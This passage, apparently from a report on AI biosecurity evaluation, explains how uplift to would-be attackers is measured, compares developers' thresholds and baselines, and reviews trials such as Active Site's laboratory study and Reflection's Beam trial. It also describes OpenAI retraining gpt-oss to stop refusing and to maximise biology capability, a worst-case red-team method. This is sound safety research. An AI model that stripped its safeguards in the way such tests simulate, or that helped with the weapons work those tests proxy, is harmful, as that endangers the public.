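"Without human intervention" is a hard condition to meet. Suppose an automated system has a 90% chance of completing each stage of a ten-stage cycle. If the stages are independent, it completes the whole cycle only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). A person who could fix one or two failures would improve the odds a lot. But automation makes the cycle easier to repeat. Five independent attempts would give an 88% chance of at least one success, so a system that usually fails could still be dangerous if nobody limits how often it can try.

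This part of the threshold depends on both the model and the equipment connected to it. The same model might be far below Critical in a chat window and much closer to it when connected to a laboratory. An assessor therefore has to state which equipment the test assumes. A developer that tests only with the equipment it has today could reach a correct verdict that becomes outdated when a customer connects the model to better equipment.

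### Testing the parts and testing the whole

The Frontier Model Forum also warns that an agent combined with a biological tool may have abilities that aren't apparent when assessors test each separately. The language model may pass because it can't design a protein, and the biological model may pass because a beginner can't operate it, but together they might let a beginner design a protein.

The Forum recommends testing the systems in combination, including how well an agent chooses tools, carries out long tasks and improves a design over several rounds. It also wants developers to test whether an agent can rebuild a restricted tool from published papers, because an assessor who checks only the tools an agent can already access might underestimate what it could do later.

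The Forum's brief is preliminary and draws on conversations with experts. It doesn't report a harmful ability that appeared only in combination. Combinations can also fail in ways that their parts don't, for example when an agent misreads a tool's output and bases its next step on the mistake. But there are hardly any tests that could show whether a combination has harmful abilities that its parts lack, so the absence of a confirmed example isn't very reassuring.

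Testing every combination of language models and tools would be impossible. Twenty language models and the 1,196 models in Epoch AI's database would make nearly 24,000 pairs, not counting agents that use several tools at once. But the Forum notes that tools differ greatly in risk and maturity. Testing the same 20 language models with only the 13 or so tools that seem most open to misuse would leave about 260 pairs, many of which could share tests.

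It is less clear who should run these tests. A university that releases a biological model usually can't test it with a company's unreleased agent, and the company may not know what the university will publish next. The Forum says that no organisation can manage these risks alone. A government institute with early access to both kinds of system could run some of the tests, but would have to repeat them whenever a much better agent or tool came out.

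## What counts as uplift, and compared with what?

To measure uplift, assessors must compare a result with AI to a result without it, whether they test one system or a combination. The apparent size of the uplift depends on how they express the difference and on which tools people can still use in the test without AI.

### Differences and ratios

Suppose 1% of novices who attempt a project succeed without AI and 4% succeed with it. The uplift is 3 percentage points if measured as a difference and fourfold if measured as a ratio. A critic could correctly say that AI quadruples the chance of success, and a developer could correctly reply that 96% of novices still fail.

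| Success without AI | Success with AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 3 points | 4 |
| 10% | 40% | 30 points | 4 |
| 50% | 53% | 3 points | 1.06 |
| 0% | 3% | 3 points | Undefined |

The difference is more useful than the ratio for estimating harm, because multiplying it by the number of attempts gives the number of extra successes, as in the earlier comparison of novices and experts. The ratio gives that number only if the assessor also knows the success rate without AI. The ratio is also unstable when that rate is low. If one of 100 people succeeds without AI and four of 100 succeed with it, a single extra success in the first group would halve the ratio from 4 to 2, while the difference would fall only from 3 percentage points to 2.

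Many studies can't measure success, so they compare marks for written plans. Neither the difference between two marks nor their ratio then translates directly into risk. A plan that earns 40 marks isn't twice as likely to work as one that earns 20, and both might fail completely.

### A chain of steps

The multiplication used earlier for an automated laboratory also applies to a human attacker. If an attack requires five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the overall chance is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If AI raises the chance at each step to 70%, the overall chance rises to 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

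If one of the five steps has a 10% chance of success and AI can't help with it, raising the other four from 50% to 70% lifts the overall chance of success from 0.6% to only 2.4%.

| What AI changes | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five steps, from 50% to 70% | 3.1% | 16.8% | 13.7 points | 5.4 |
| Four steps, from 50% to 70%; the fifth stays at 10% | 0.6% | 2.4% | 1.8 points | 3.8 |
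| Only the hardest step, from 10% to 50%; the others stay at 50% | 0.6% | 3.1% | 2.5 points | 5 |

The unaided step makes the difference almost eight times smaller but reduces the ratio much less. One advantage of the ratio is that if an exercise covers only the steps that AI affects, the ratio it finds also applies to the whole chain, however hard the missing steps are. The difference it finds would be far too large for the whole chain. However, the ratio applies to the whole chain only if the AI has no effect on the missing steps.

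The last row of the table shows why a model that helps with one step can matter more than one that helps with four. The Frontier Model Forum recommends "bottleneck assessments", which check whether a model significantly outperforms people's other resources on particular tasks. An average score across all the tasks could hide a large improvement at the one step that stops most people.

The multiplication assumes the steps are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose half the attackers are able people with a 90% chance at each step, and the other half have a 10% chance. The average at each step is still 50%, but overall success is about 30% instead of 3%, because the same able people tend to get through every step. An assessor who tests each step on new participants, with the earlier work already done for them, would miss this. The right figure for each step is the chance of success among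 people who have completed the steps before it.

Dependence between steps can also make success less likely. An unnoticed early mistake may ruin later work, and a model that misunderstands the project may give bad advice throughout. However, attackers may be able to repeat a failed step or find a way around it. The five-step calculation shows how much one obstacle can matter, but it can't be used to estimate the actual probability of an attack.

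### What a success rate leaves out

AI can help an attacker without changing the chance of eventual success. The Frontier Model Forum describes most developers' shared threshold as help that meaningfully reduces the expertise, resources or time a low-skilled attacker needs.

Anthropic's earlier threshold for help to novices assumed they had funding and up to a year. If a model shortened the work from ten months to two, a test of whether people could finish within the year would show no uplift. But the saving could matter, because a shorter project leaves the authorities less time to discover it. If the authorities have a 5% chance of discovering a project each month, a 24-month project has a 29% chance of escaping notice, compared with 54% for a 12-month project.

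A lower cost may bring in more attackers. If ten groups could afford a project before and fifty can afford it now, five times as many could try, even if each group's chance of success stays the same. AI could also make the resulting weapon more harmful without changing the success rate. OpenAI's "net new" criterion allows for some of these changes.

Several small changes can combine into a large one. If a model increased the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success by 50% each, the expected harm would be about 3.4 times as large (1.5³). An assessor who looked at each change separately might call each one modest.

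### Which tools belong in the comparison?

Assessors use at least four baselines, which differ mainly in how they treat AI models that already exist.

| Baseline | Where it appears | What counts as uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | OpenAI's High threshold | Everything that the tested model adds to those tools, even if rival models offer the same help |
| Best AI models of 2023 | Anthropic's CB-2 threshold | Only what goes beyond the abilities of those models |
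| Internet search without AI | The control groups in most trials | Everything that the model adds to today's web |
| Tools and models now available | Amazon's and Meta's thresholds; comparisons between open-weight models | Only what existing tools don't already provide |

OpenAI's baseline predates ChatGPT, so it leaves out essentially all the help people now get from chatbots. OpenAI was still using the framework that contains this baseline in October 2026, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026).

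OpenAI's legal compliance document uses different baselines for neighbouring tiers. The middle tier repeats the comparison with 2021, while the lowest covers models that offer minimal advantage over public information or search engines, with no year given. OpenAI lists step-by-step guidance with specific parameters as an example of the lowest tier, though many readers wouldn't consider that a minimal advantage. Many search engines also now answer questions with AI-written text, so comparing a model with them sets a different baseline than it would have in 2021.

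For its CB-2 threshold, Anthropic compares what a team could do with the model to what it could do without it, for example in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The company's earlier threshold for novices used the online resources of 2023 as the baseline, but its current one, CB-1, doesn't specify a year. Even with a fixed baseline, verdicts aren't comparable if the rest of the threshold changes. Anthropic revised the CB-2 threshold in May 2026, so "no" verdicts from before and after that date may mean different things.

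Old baselines are also hard to recreate. Researchers can forbid chatbots in a trial, but they can't easily give participants the web as it was in 2021 or make them forget what they have since learned from AI. Most trials therefore use today's internet without AI as a substitute.

### Fixed and moving baselines

Suppose 1% of novices could complete a project in 2021, and each of the next five AI releases raises that rate by two percentage points, to 11% after the last. A developer regards a gain of at least five points as meaningful. Compared with the 2021 baseline, the third release meets that threshold because it brings the success rate to 7%. If the developer compares each release only with the one before, none meets it, even though novices end up eleven times as likely to succeed. If the developer measured those release-to-release gains as ratios, the danger would even seem to be growing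 more slowly, since the first release triples the success rate and the last raises it by less than a quarter.

The Frontier Model Forum calls this a "shifting goalpost" and sees a fixed baseline year as one way to prevent it. But it warns that a fixed baseline may be too inflexible in the long run. Once several models have passed the threshold, the baseline no longer distinguishes between them. A new model weaker than every model on the market would still count as a large uplift over 2021, although withholding it would hardly make anyone safer.

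Comparing a model with its rivals is a sensible way to estimate what one release would change, but a poor way to measure responsibility. If two companies' models each raise novices' success rate from 1% to 9%, and using both gives no further gain, each company can truthfully report that its model adds nothing when the other's is already available. Neither company is then accountable for the eight-percentage-point increase that the two models produce together.

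Developers recognise this problem in their policies. Anthropic describes a marginal risk analysis as an argument that its systems' risks are relatively lower given the risks that other AI systems "unavoidably" pose. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve an ordinary risk report, but the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve one if such an analysis plays a major role in the decision. Anthropic also promises to say when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total. These rules make the argument more visible, but a rival could still justify its own models by calling the risks from Anthropic's unavoidable.

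OpenAI uses both kinds of baseline. It compares a model's abilities with the tools available in 2021, but considers the risk from other companies' models when it judges whether its safeguards are sufficient. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to show that they are.

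The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* approves of this section, partly because it might make OpenAI readier to admit that its safeguards are inadequate, but doubts that the company would keep its promise to have more protective safeguards than the rival. Even if OpenAI kept it, the promise sets a low bar when the rival is careless. If the rival's safeguards stopped 20% of misuse, OpenAI could meet it with safeguards that stopped 30%. Limiting the risk therefore depends mostly on the condition about overall risk, and the company again decides what "meaningfully" means.

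### OpenAI's worst-case estimate

The comparison with rivals is especially important for open-weight models, which a developer can't withdraw after release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a team at OpenAI studied the company's open-weight model gpt-oss before its release. Attackers can retrain such a model, so testing only the released version could underestimate the danger. The team therefore trained a version that no longer refused harmful requests, then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing power, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

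The team then compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its High threshold, and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on the other tests. It also remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It was generally more capable than the other open-weight models, although some of its leads were within the margin of error. In SecureBio's external tests, it scored about three to five points higher than a DeepSeek model with web browsing, and about the same as o3.

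Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss posed "minimal marginal risk" compared with existing open-weight models, though it might add a small amount of biological capability. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

The comparison was uneven because the team retrained only its own model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore underestimated the worst case for rival models. This probably strengthens their conclusion, since retraining the rivals too would have narrowed gpt-oss's lead or reversed it.

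The absolute risk is less certain. The comparison with o3 is reassuring only if OpenAI was right to place o3 below High, and by then OpenAI was already treating another model, ChatGPT Agent, as High. Wallace and colleagues say they gave more weight to the change in risk relative to existing technology because nobody can intervene meaningfully after an open release. The same problem could equally justify more attention to absolute risk, since a mistake would be permanent.

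### The Beam trial

An open release also changes the baseline for the next one. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares the company's first open-weight model, Beam, with twelve others, including gpt-oss. Reflection rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited", which it defines as not materially worsening the threat relative to comparable open-weight models.

Beam stands out much more when compared with human experts than when compared with other models. On SecureBio's test of practical knowledge about human pathogens, Beam scored 61%, about twice the 31% that SecureBio uses as a reference for human experts. Beam's score was the highest of the 13 models, but five were within a percentage point of each other and all 13 beat the human reference.

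Reflection also ran a small trial in which twenty participants with no scientific education beyond school had five hours to write a laboratory plan for a project involving a dangerous virus. Ten used only Beam, and ten used only Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. An expert marked each plan against 14 weighted criteria, and the trial involved no laboratory work.

| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
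| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Mean score | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Participants who scored zero | 9 | 8 |
| Highest score | about 4 | 56 |

One Kimi K3 user earned about 85% of that group's points. Without that person, the group's mean falls from 6.6 to about 1.1. *Beam Model Technical Report* says the result is not statistically significant but still finds evidence of a slight safety advantage for Beam. It then says that, given the small sample and the outlier, "we can only conclude that neither model offers material bio uplift" to novices.

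The trial can't support that conclusion, because no participants worked without AI. It measured a difference between two models, and both could provide a lot of uplift or none. The score of 56 might represent a large gain for one person in ten if people without AI would all have scored zero, or hardly any gain if that participant would have done well with an ordinary search engine.

Small samples also make it harder to rule out uplift, though Reflection uses the point in the opposite direction. Suppose a score above 50 counts as real progress. None of the ten Beam users scored that high, but even if 26% of all such novices could, a group of ten would include none of them about one time in twenty. To rule out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence, a trial would need about 300 participants and no successes. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference if the rate rose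 from 1% to 4%, as in the opening example, a trial would need about 420 people in each group.

The evidence for Beam's advantage is just as weak. Three of the twenty participants scored above zero, and two of them used Kimi K3. If the models were equally helpful, at least two of those three would be in the Kimi K3 group by chance half the time.

The outlying score of 56 may be the most important result here. The median of zero means that the typical participant made no measurable progress, but an assessor of rare catastrophes also cares about the unusual person who does. Even so, the score doesn't show that Kimi K3 is dangerous, because a partly correct plan is far from a working weapon.

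The zeros are also hard to interpret. If the marking was too strict to register small improvements, the trial could hardly have detected differences between the models. The participants also had less training than the novices described in CB-1 or OpenAI's High threshold. If the version of Beam in the trial still refused some harmful requests, its low scores may partly reflect refusals that a skilled attacker could remove with further training, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

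Reflection treats the trial as one piece of evidence among several and notes that it covered a single pathogen and no practical skill. Beam scored similarly to its rivals on the knowledge tests, which better supports the "Limited" rating because that rating is only a claim about marginal risk. The similar scores don't support the broader claim that neither model materially helps novices.

### How many novices must succeed?

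The word "material" in Reflection's conclusion has no agreed meaning. Frontier Model Forum finds that developers require "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, and that these vague terms make their conclusions hard to compare. It distinguishes four ways of setting a threshold, but only some of them avoid this problem.

| Type of threshold | What it sets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | A maximum amount of computing power for training | Easy to measure, but more computing power doesn't always mean more danger |
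| Capability | An ability that would matter in a threat scenario | Measurable, but only an indirect sign of risk |
| Outcome-based | A harmful scenario, with a test of how much the model contributes to it | Closer to real harm, but realistic scenarios are hard to define |
| Risk | An unacceptable likelihood or severity of harm | The most direct, but nobody can estimate it reliably |

Most developers use capability or outcome-based thresholds for biology, so they have to decide how much help a model must give to cross the threshold. Compute thresholds avoid this judgement because they don't measure what a model can do. A risk threshold would use a number instead of an adjective such as "significant", if the risk could be calculated.

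*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes OpenAI's High threshold for not specifying whether "meaningful" assistance must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. If 10,000 novices tried, the first reading would require one success and the second 10,000. Amazon's threshold is somewhat clearer because it requires that a non-expert could "reliably" produce and deploy a weapon. A rise in novices' success rate from 1% to 4% would hardly meet that standard, but it could count as meaningful under OpenAI's wording.

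Developers have reasons not to put an exact number in the threshold. No affordable trial can distinguish a success rate of 0.01% from zero, and developers have to combine several kinds of evidence that don't share a scale. A precise figure could also give a false impression of certainty. But a developer could state roughly what it is trying to rule out, for example that more than one in a hundred people with a science degree could succeed within a year using its model, compared with at most one in a thousand using the tools of 2021. Outsiders could then judge whether a study with ten people in each group was large enough to test this.

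## What have experiments on uplift found?

Experiments have found that AI helps novices a good deal with written work in biology, but the only large laboratory trial found no clear effect on whether they finished the work. So few novices finished, with or without AI, that the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. It also used models from mid-2025, and nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with models released in 2026.

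RAND and OpenAI published the best-known early trials in 2024, both of which tested planning on paper. RAND's participants planned a hypothetical attack using either the internet alone or the internet and one of two chatbots. Compared with the internet-only group, one chatbot's users scored slightly lower and the other's slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Participants used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help, so the trial may have understated the models' abilities. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, using a research version of GPT-4 that refused less often. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with access to the model scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but OpenAI could not rule out chance. Researchers have since repeated such tests with much stronger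 models and added longer written tasks and some laboratory work.

### Scores on biology tests

The best-known biology benchmark, or standard set of test questions, is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. Its 322 questions are about troubleshooting experiments. Test takers must pick out every correct statement from a list, so guessing rarely works. Even with only four statements, guessing at each one gets them all right one time in 16.

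Specialists find the test difficult too. Three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of it, Hindustan Times reports, while the latest models in May 2026 scored between 55% and 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists. According to METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts in early 2025 on questions in their own specialties.

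Government testers have seen the same pattern on questions they keep private. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), people with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% on the institute's open-ended biology questions, while the best models scored up to about 61%. On questions about fixing failed experiments, experts scored 44% and the best models a little over 80%.

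These scores show that the models can supply a lot of relevant information, but in a test, somebody else has already noticed the problem and described it accurately. In a laboratory, a novice has to do both. They may not realise that anything is wrong until days later, and may then leave out the one detail the model needs.

### Novices with a chatbot

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested whether novices could use the models' abilities. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments and gave them eight sets of tasks, from multiple-choice questions to computing problems that took up to 13 hours. Without AI, participants could search the internet but had to avoid AI summaries in the results. With AI, they could also use several leading models of mid-2025, including o3 and Google's Gemini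 2.5 Pro, and check one model's answer against another's.

Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI had an accuracy of a little over 17%, compared with about 5% for novices with only the internet. That is a difference of about 12 percentage points, or about three and a half times the accuracy. The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure compares odds, meaning the number of right answers for each wrong one. The improvement is large by any of these measures, though novices with AI still got most of their answers wrong.

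Although 57 people took part, most of the evidence on written questions comes from ten of them. These ten had no science background and answered the questions in six of the eight sets, switching between working with AI and working without it. Switching is a sensible design because it compares people with themselves. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and typically completed one computing problem each, either with AI or without. Some participants had experience testing language models, so they may have been better at using AI than most biology novices.

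Novices with AI did better than experts without it on three of the four question sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. This weakens the comparison with experts, but it can't explain the gap between novices with and without AI.

The models often did better alone than the novices did when using them. Hindustan Times reports that the assisted novices scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, about half the score of the latest models. Part of that gap may exist because the latest models are newer than the ones the novices used, but Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in their own data and conclude that people weren't making full use of the models.

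On a multiple-choice test, a novice could have scored higher by copying the model's answer, so uplift could rise as people learn to use the models better, even if the models stay the same. The models' refusals didn't stop many people, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty obtaining the information they needed.

### Written protocols

A protocol, meaning step-by-step instructions for an experiment, is closer to what an attacker would need than an answer to a test question. The UK AI Security Institute asked non-experts to write protocols for laboratory work with a virus, using either leading AI models or the internet alone. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

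The Institute doesn't report how many people succeeded in each group, so the practical size of the effect is unclear. If 1% of people could write a feasible protocol without AI, multiplying the odds by 4.7 would raise that share to 4.5%. If half could, the share would rise to 82%.

The Institute scores AI-written protocols out of ten for feasibility. A score below five means at least one essential part is missing. The Institute also had selected protocols tested in a laboratory to check that the scores were meaningful. These tests are better evidence than scores alone, but a beginner might still fail to carry out a protocol that worked in the laboratory.

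Experts also write better plans with AI. In a 2026 trial by Anthropic with 33 participants, biologists with PhDs earned 64% of the available marks with AI and 37% with the internet alone, a ratio of about 1.7. Even the best plans had flaws that kept the markers from judging them fully viable. Anthropic had reported a ratio of 1.97 in a 2025 trial of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, but the two trials used different tasks, so the lower ratio doesn't mean the newer models were less helpful.

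### A trial in the laboratory

Hands-on trials are much rarer because they take far longer to run. In 2025, researchers ran a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States with ten employees who had no laboratory experience. They attempted a harmless genetic-engineering task, some with an AI reasoning model and the others with only the internet. The AI users seemed to do slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and with ten people only a very large difference could have reached significance.

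*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial about fifteen times as large, run by the non-profit Active Site. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people to work with either the internet alone or the internet and leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The models' safety classifiers, which normally block dangerous answers, were off. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

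Participants attempted five tasks that together model the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The team counted three of these as core tasks. For safety, the trial used a virus that can't multiply by itself. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructor, and the team told them only what they had to achieve. Participants could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group a participant belonged to.

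About four in five participants were undergraduates, and half studied biological subjects, so they were quite similar to the people with basic technical backgrounds described in Anthropic's CB-1 threshold. An attacker might have more time than the participants did, but would have to find a laboratory and materials, which the trial supplied.

Before the trial, Hong and colleagues registered one main measure of success, which was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. The table shows the result on this measure and some of their other findings. They calculated the two pooled estimates later by combining evidence from all five tasks.

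| Measure | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Completed the single task with the clearest difference | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| Pooled estimate for all three core tasks | | | 1.32 (0.69–2.35) |
| Pooled estimate for a typical task of this kind | | | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) |

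### What nine successes can rule out

Only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks, with a slightly higher success rate in the internet group. One more success among the AI users would have made the two groups almost equal, and two more would have put them ahead. Chance could easily have produced such a small difference, so the result is no evidence that AI made people worse at the work.

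The confidence interval on the main measure is wide, ranging from a completion rate three quarters lower with AI to one more than two and a half times as high. In percentage points, a standard calculation gives a range from about 10 points lower with AI to about 7 points higher.

The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect. If the models of mid-2025 had enabled one in four of these novices to finish, about 19 of the 77 AI users would have finished, but only four did. The trial can't rule out that AI doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to about 13%. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. The main result tells assessors almost nothing about whether AI enables even one more novice in a hundred to finish.

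Most participants failed at least one core task, so the main measure leaves out nearly everything they did achieve. To use more of the data, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and participants' skill. They estimated that the success rate on a typical task of this kind is about 1.4 times as high with AI as without it, and that there is an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

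The figure of about 1.4 deserves less weight than the main result, because the team decided on the pooled analysis only after seeing that few people had finished. It refers to a single typical task, not the whole job. The estimate for all three core tasks is slightly lower, at 1.32, and the intervals for both estimates include no effect as well as a doubling.

### Signs of partial progress

The AI users did somewhat better on most of the intermediate measures. On four of the five tasks, more of them succeeded, and on the task with the clearest difference, they succeeded about six days sooner and with fewer attempts.

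At that task, the difference became statistically significant when the team counted only people who had attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, with 79.7% of the AI users succeeding compared with 62.5% of the others. However, the team made several comparisons, and any of them might have come out significant by chance. Leaving out people who stopped attending also weakens the protection of random assignment, because the people who stayed may differ between the groups.

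Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and AI users had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These 21 leads are much weaker evidence than 21 separate experiments would be, because the steps within a task come in sequence. Somebody who reaches the sixth step has already passed the first five, so an early lead tends to carry over to later steps. When the team analysed how far people got in each task, the probability that AI had helped ranged from 81% to 96%.

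If AI helps people get further without finishing, an eight-week trial may understate the danger, because people who had reached a late step might have finished with more time. But they might instead have stayed stuck at a point where AI couldn't help, and more time would have made little difference. The trial can't show which would have happened.

### Why the written and laboratory results differ

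The written and laboratory results conflict less than they appear to. Zhang and colleagues' estimate of 4.16 is for answering questions and solving problems on a computer, while Hong and colleagues' estimate of 0.79 is for completing a long chain of physical tasks, any one of which could stop a participant. Even if AI had helped equally with everything that can be written down, we would expect a smaller and less certain effect in the laboratory.

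A lack of tacit knowledge could explain much of the difference. The novices needed physical skills that are hard to learn from text, and participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any other resource, including any single language model. This fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument that a person needs more than explicit instructions.

Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". SecureBio and RAND have since investigated how much this mattered. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) compares participants' chats with the models to their laboratory notebooks.

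The researchers looked closely at part of one task that participants could do entirely on a computer. According to the notebooks, only 29 of the AI users had used a plan that could have worked in their final attempts, although 56 had originally been counted as getting this part right. Twelve completed the task, so the success rate in the hands-on part was 41% among people with a workable plan. The original count had put this rate at 21%, which made a lack of practical skill look like the main problem.

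If all 60 people who got as far as requesting materials had started with a workable plan, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because people who avoid mistakes in planning may also be more careful in the laboratory. Still, it suggests that better advice could have made a noticeable difference. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know how many of the people with faulty plans would have failed anyway.

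Tacit knowledge may still matter despite this analysis, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed. A mistake in someone's notebook could also have been their own rather than the model's. The internet group completed this task about as often as the AI users (18% compared with 16%), so the bad advice seems to have roughly cancelled out whatever help the models gave.

A third possible explanation is that the novices didn't use the models well. For example, 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded an image, although a model might have spotted a problem in a photograph. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR, points out that a trial measures a model's ability combined with the user's ability to draw on it. Many people may be slow to learn how to use a new model, and other companies may need months to build useful tools around it.

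The trial offers little evidence that heavier use of the models would have helped. In the one task with enough successes to analyse, neither the amount of text people exchanged with the models nor the number of images they uploaded clearly predicted success, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a benefit. People who were struggling may also have asked more questions, which would hide any benefit from asking them.

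The UK AI Security Institute reports a different pattern in its own laboratory studies, where novices could succeed at hard tasks with a language model and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. But it gives no figures and no success rate for people without AI. In Active Site's trial, some novices succeeded with AI and some without it, so we can infer little about uplift from the Institute's statement until it publishes the comparison. Heavy use and success could also be linked because more determined people ask more questions and keep working for longer.

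Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, the AI users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped. The two groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration. These impressions don't measure uplift, but they suggest that surveys of people who haven't tried AI for the work in question may be unreliable.

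### What forecasters expected

Before anyone knew the result, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many participants would complete the three core tasks. Thirty were superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 were biosecurity experts and 17 were virology experts. The table shows the median predictions, from *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The last column is the prediction for the AI group divided by the prediction for the internet group.

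| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' median predictions fell between those of the other two groups. Parry and colleagues conclude that the superforecasters were the most accurate and the virology experts the least, but warn that the groups were small and the differences between them uncertain. The virology experts may have been less accurate because people who have practised a skill for years forget how difficult it was to learn.

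The forecasters clearly overestimated how many AI users would finish. Four of the 77 succeeded, so the true rate could plausibly have been as high as 13%, but hardly 27% or 40%. It is less clear that the forecasters were wrong about the relative benefit of AI. The superforecasters' median forecasts imply that AI would double the success rate, which is within the trial's confidence interval. The virology experts' forecasts imply a ratio of 1.3, almost the same as the later pooled estimate for the core tasks. The experts overestimated novices in both groups, but they may have judged the relative benefit of AI better than anyone else. These ratios come from group medians, so they don't necessarily match what any individual forecaster believed.

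The surprise still matters because risk assessments often rely on experts' intuitions where evidence is missing. If virologists expect 30% of novices to succeed with the internet alone and only 6.6% do, they may also overestimate how easily novices could succeed at other laboratory work. METR considers the measured baseline one of the trial's main benefits, because researchers had disagreed about it and can now compare later results with it.

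After learning the result, most of the forecasters lowered their expectations for future trials, and some also lowered their estimates of the risk of a human-caused epidemic. For a repeat of the trial, their median prediction was that 7% of the AI users would complete the core tasks with 2026 models and 11% with 2030 models. If the 2026 prediction is right, a repeat of the same size would almost certainly be too small to distinguish the effect of AI from chance.

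### What is known about newer models

Those predictions may be too low. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the serious mistakes that the mid-2025 models had made, and handled badly written questions much better. The second improvement could matter as much as the first, since novices often don't know what to ask. Scores on biology tests have also risen faster than most forecasters expected.

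None of this measures laboratory uplift. A model's correct answer to a recorded question removes one known cause of failure, but a novice would still have to follow the advice and might fail at a later step. If better advice doubled the number of people who completed the task that SecureBio and RAND studied, and nothing else changed, the share of AI users who completed all three core tasks might rise from about 5% to 10%. A trial of the same size would probably be too small to detect that change.

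There is even less evidence about attackers who aren't novices. METR notes that the trial directly addressed only one threat model, in which a novice uses AI to do laboratory work that would otherwise be out of reach. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of uplift among experts, the group covered by OpenAI's Critical threshold. Such a trial would be harder to run because experts are harder to recruit and success at a new kind of design is harder to define than success at an established task. The work could also be misused, so it would need closer oversight.

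Laboratory trials are also slow compared with the release of new models. Setting up Active Site's trial took four people more than a year, and developers released four new leading models while it was running. The results came out about six months after the last session. Researchers can test newer models on written questions within days, which is one reason such tests still supply most of the evidence about those models.

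Cost seems to be a smaller obstacle. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with METR's figures of roughly $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another leading biology benchmark. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model to a trial is fairly cheap. METR's author says the main shortage is people who can organise such studies, and proposes running one about every six months to check whether the quicker tests are still reliable.

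Under this proposal, a developer would sometimes release a model months before a trial could measure how much the model helps with laboratory work. METR's author considers this tolerable when misuse is unlikely and the developer can tighten the safeguards later. The proposal would not work for open-weight models, or for models that could do intolerable harm before the next trial produces results.

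## How do developers decide that a model has crossed a threshold?

Laboratory trials finish too late for most release decisions, so developers usually have to decide on incomplete evidence whether a model has crossed a threshold. Their decision then depends heavily on the burden of proof. A developer can wait to add safeguards until it has shown that a model has a dangerous ability, which assessors call ruling the ability in, or it can add them unless it has shown that the model lacks the ability, which they call ruling it out.

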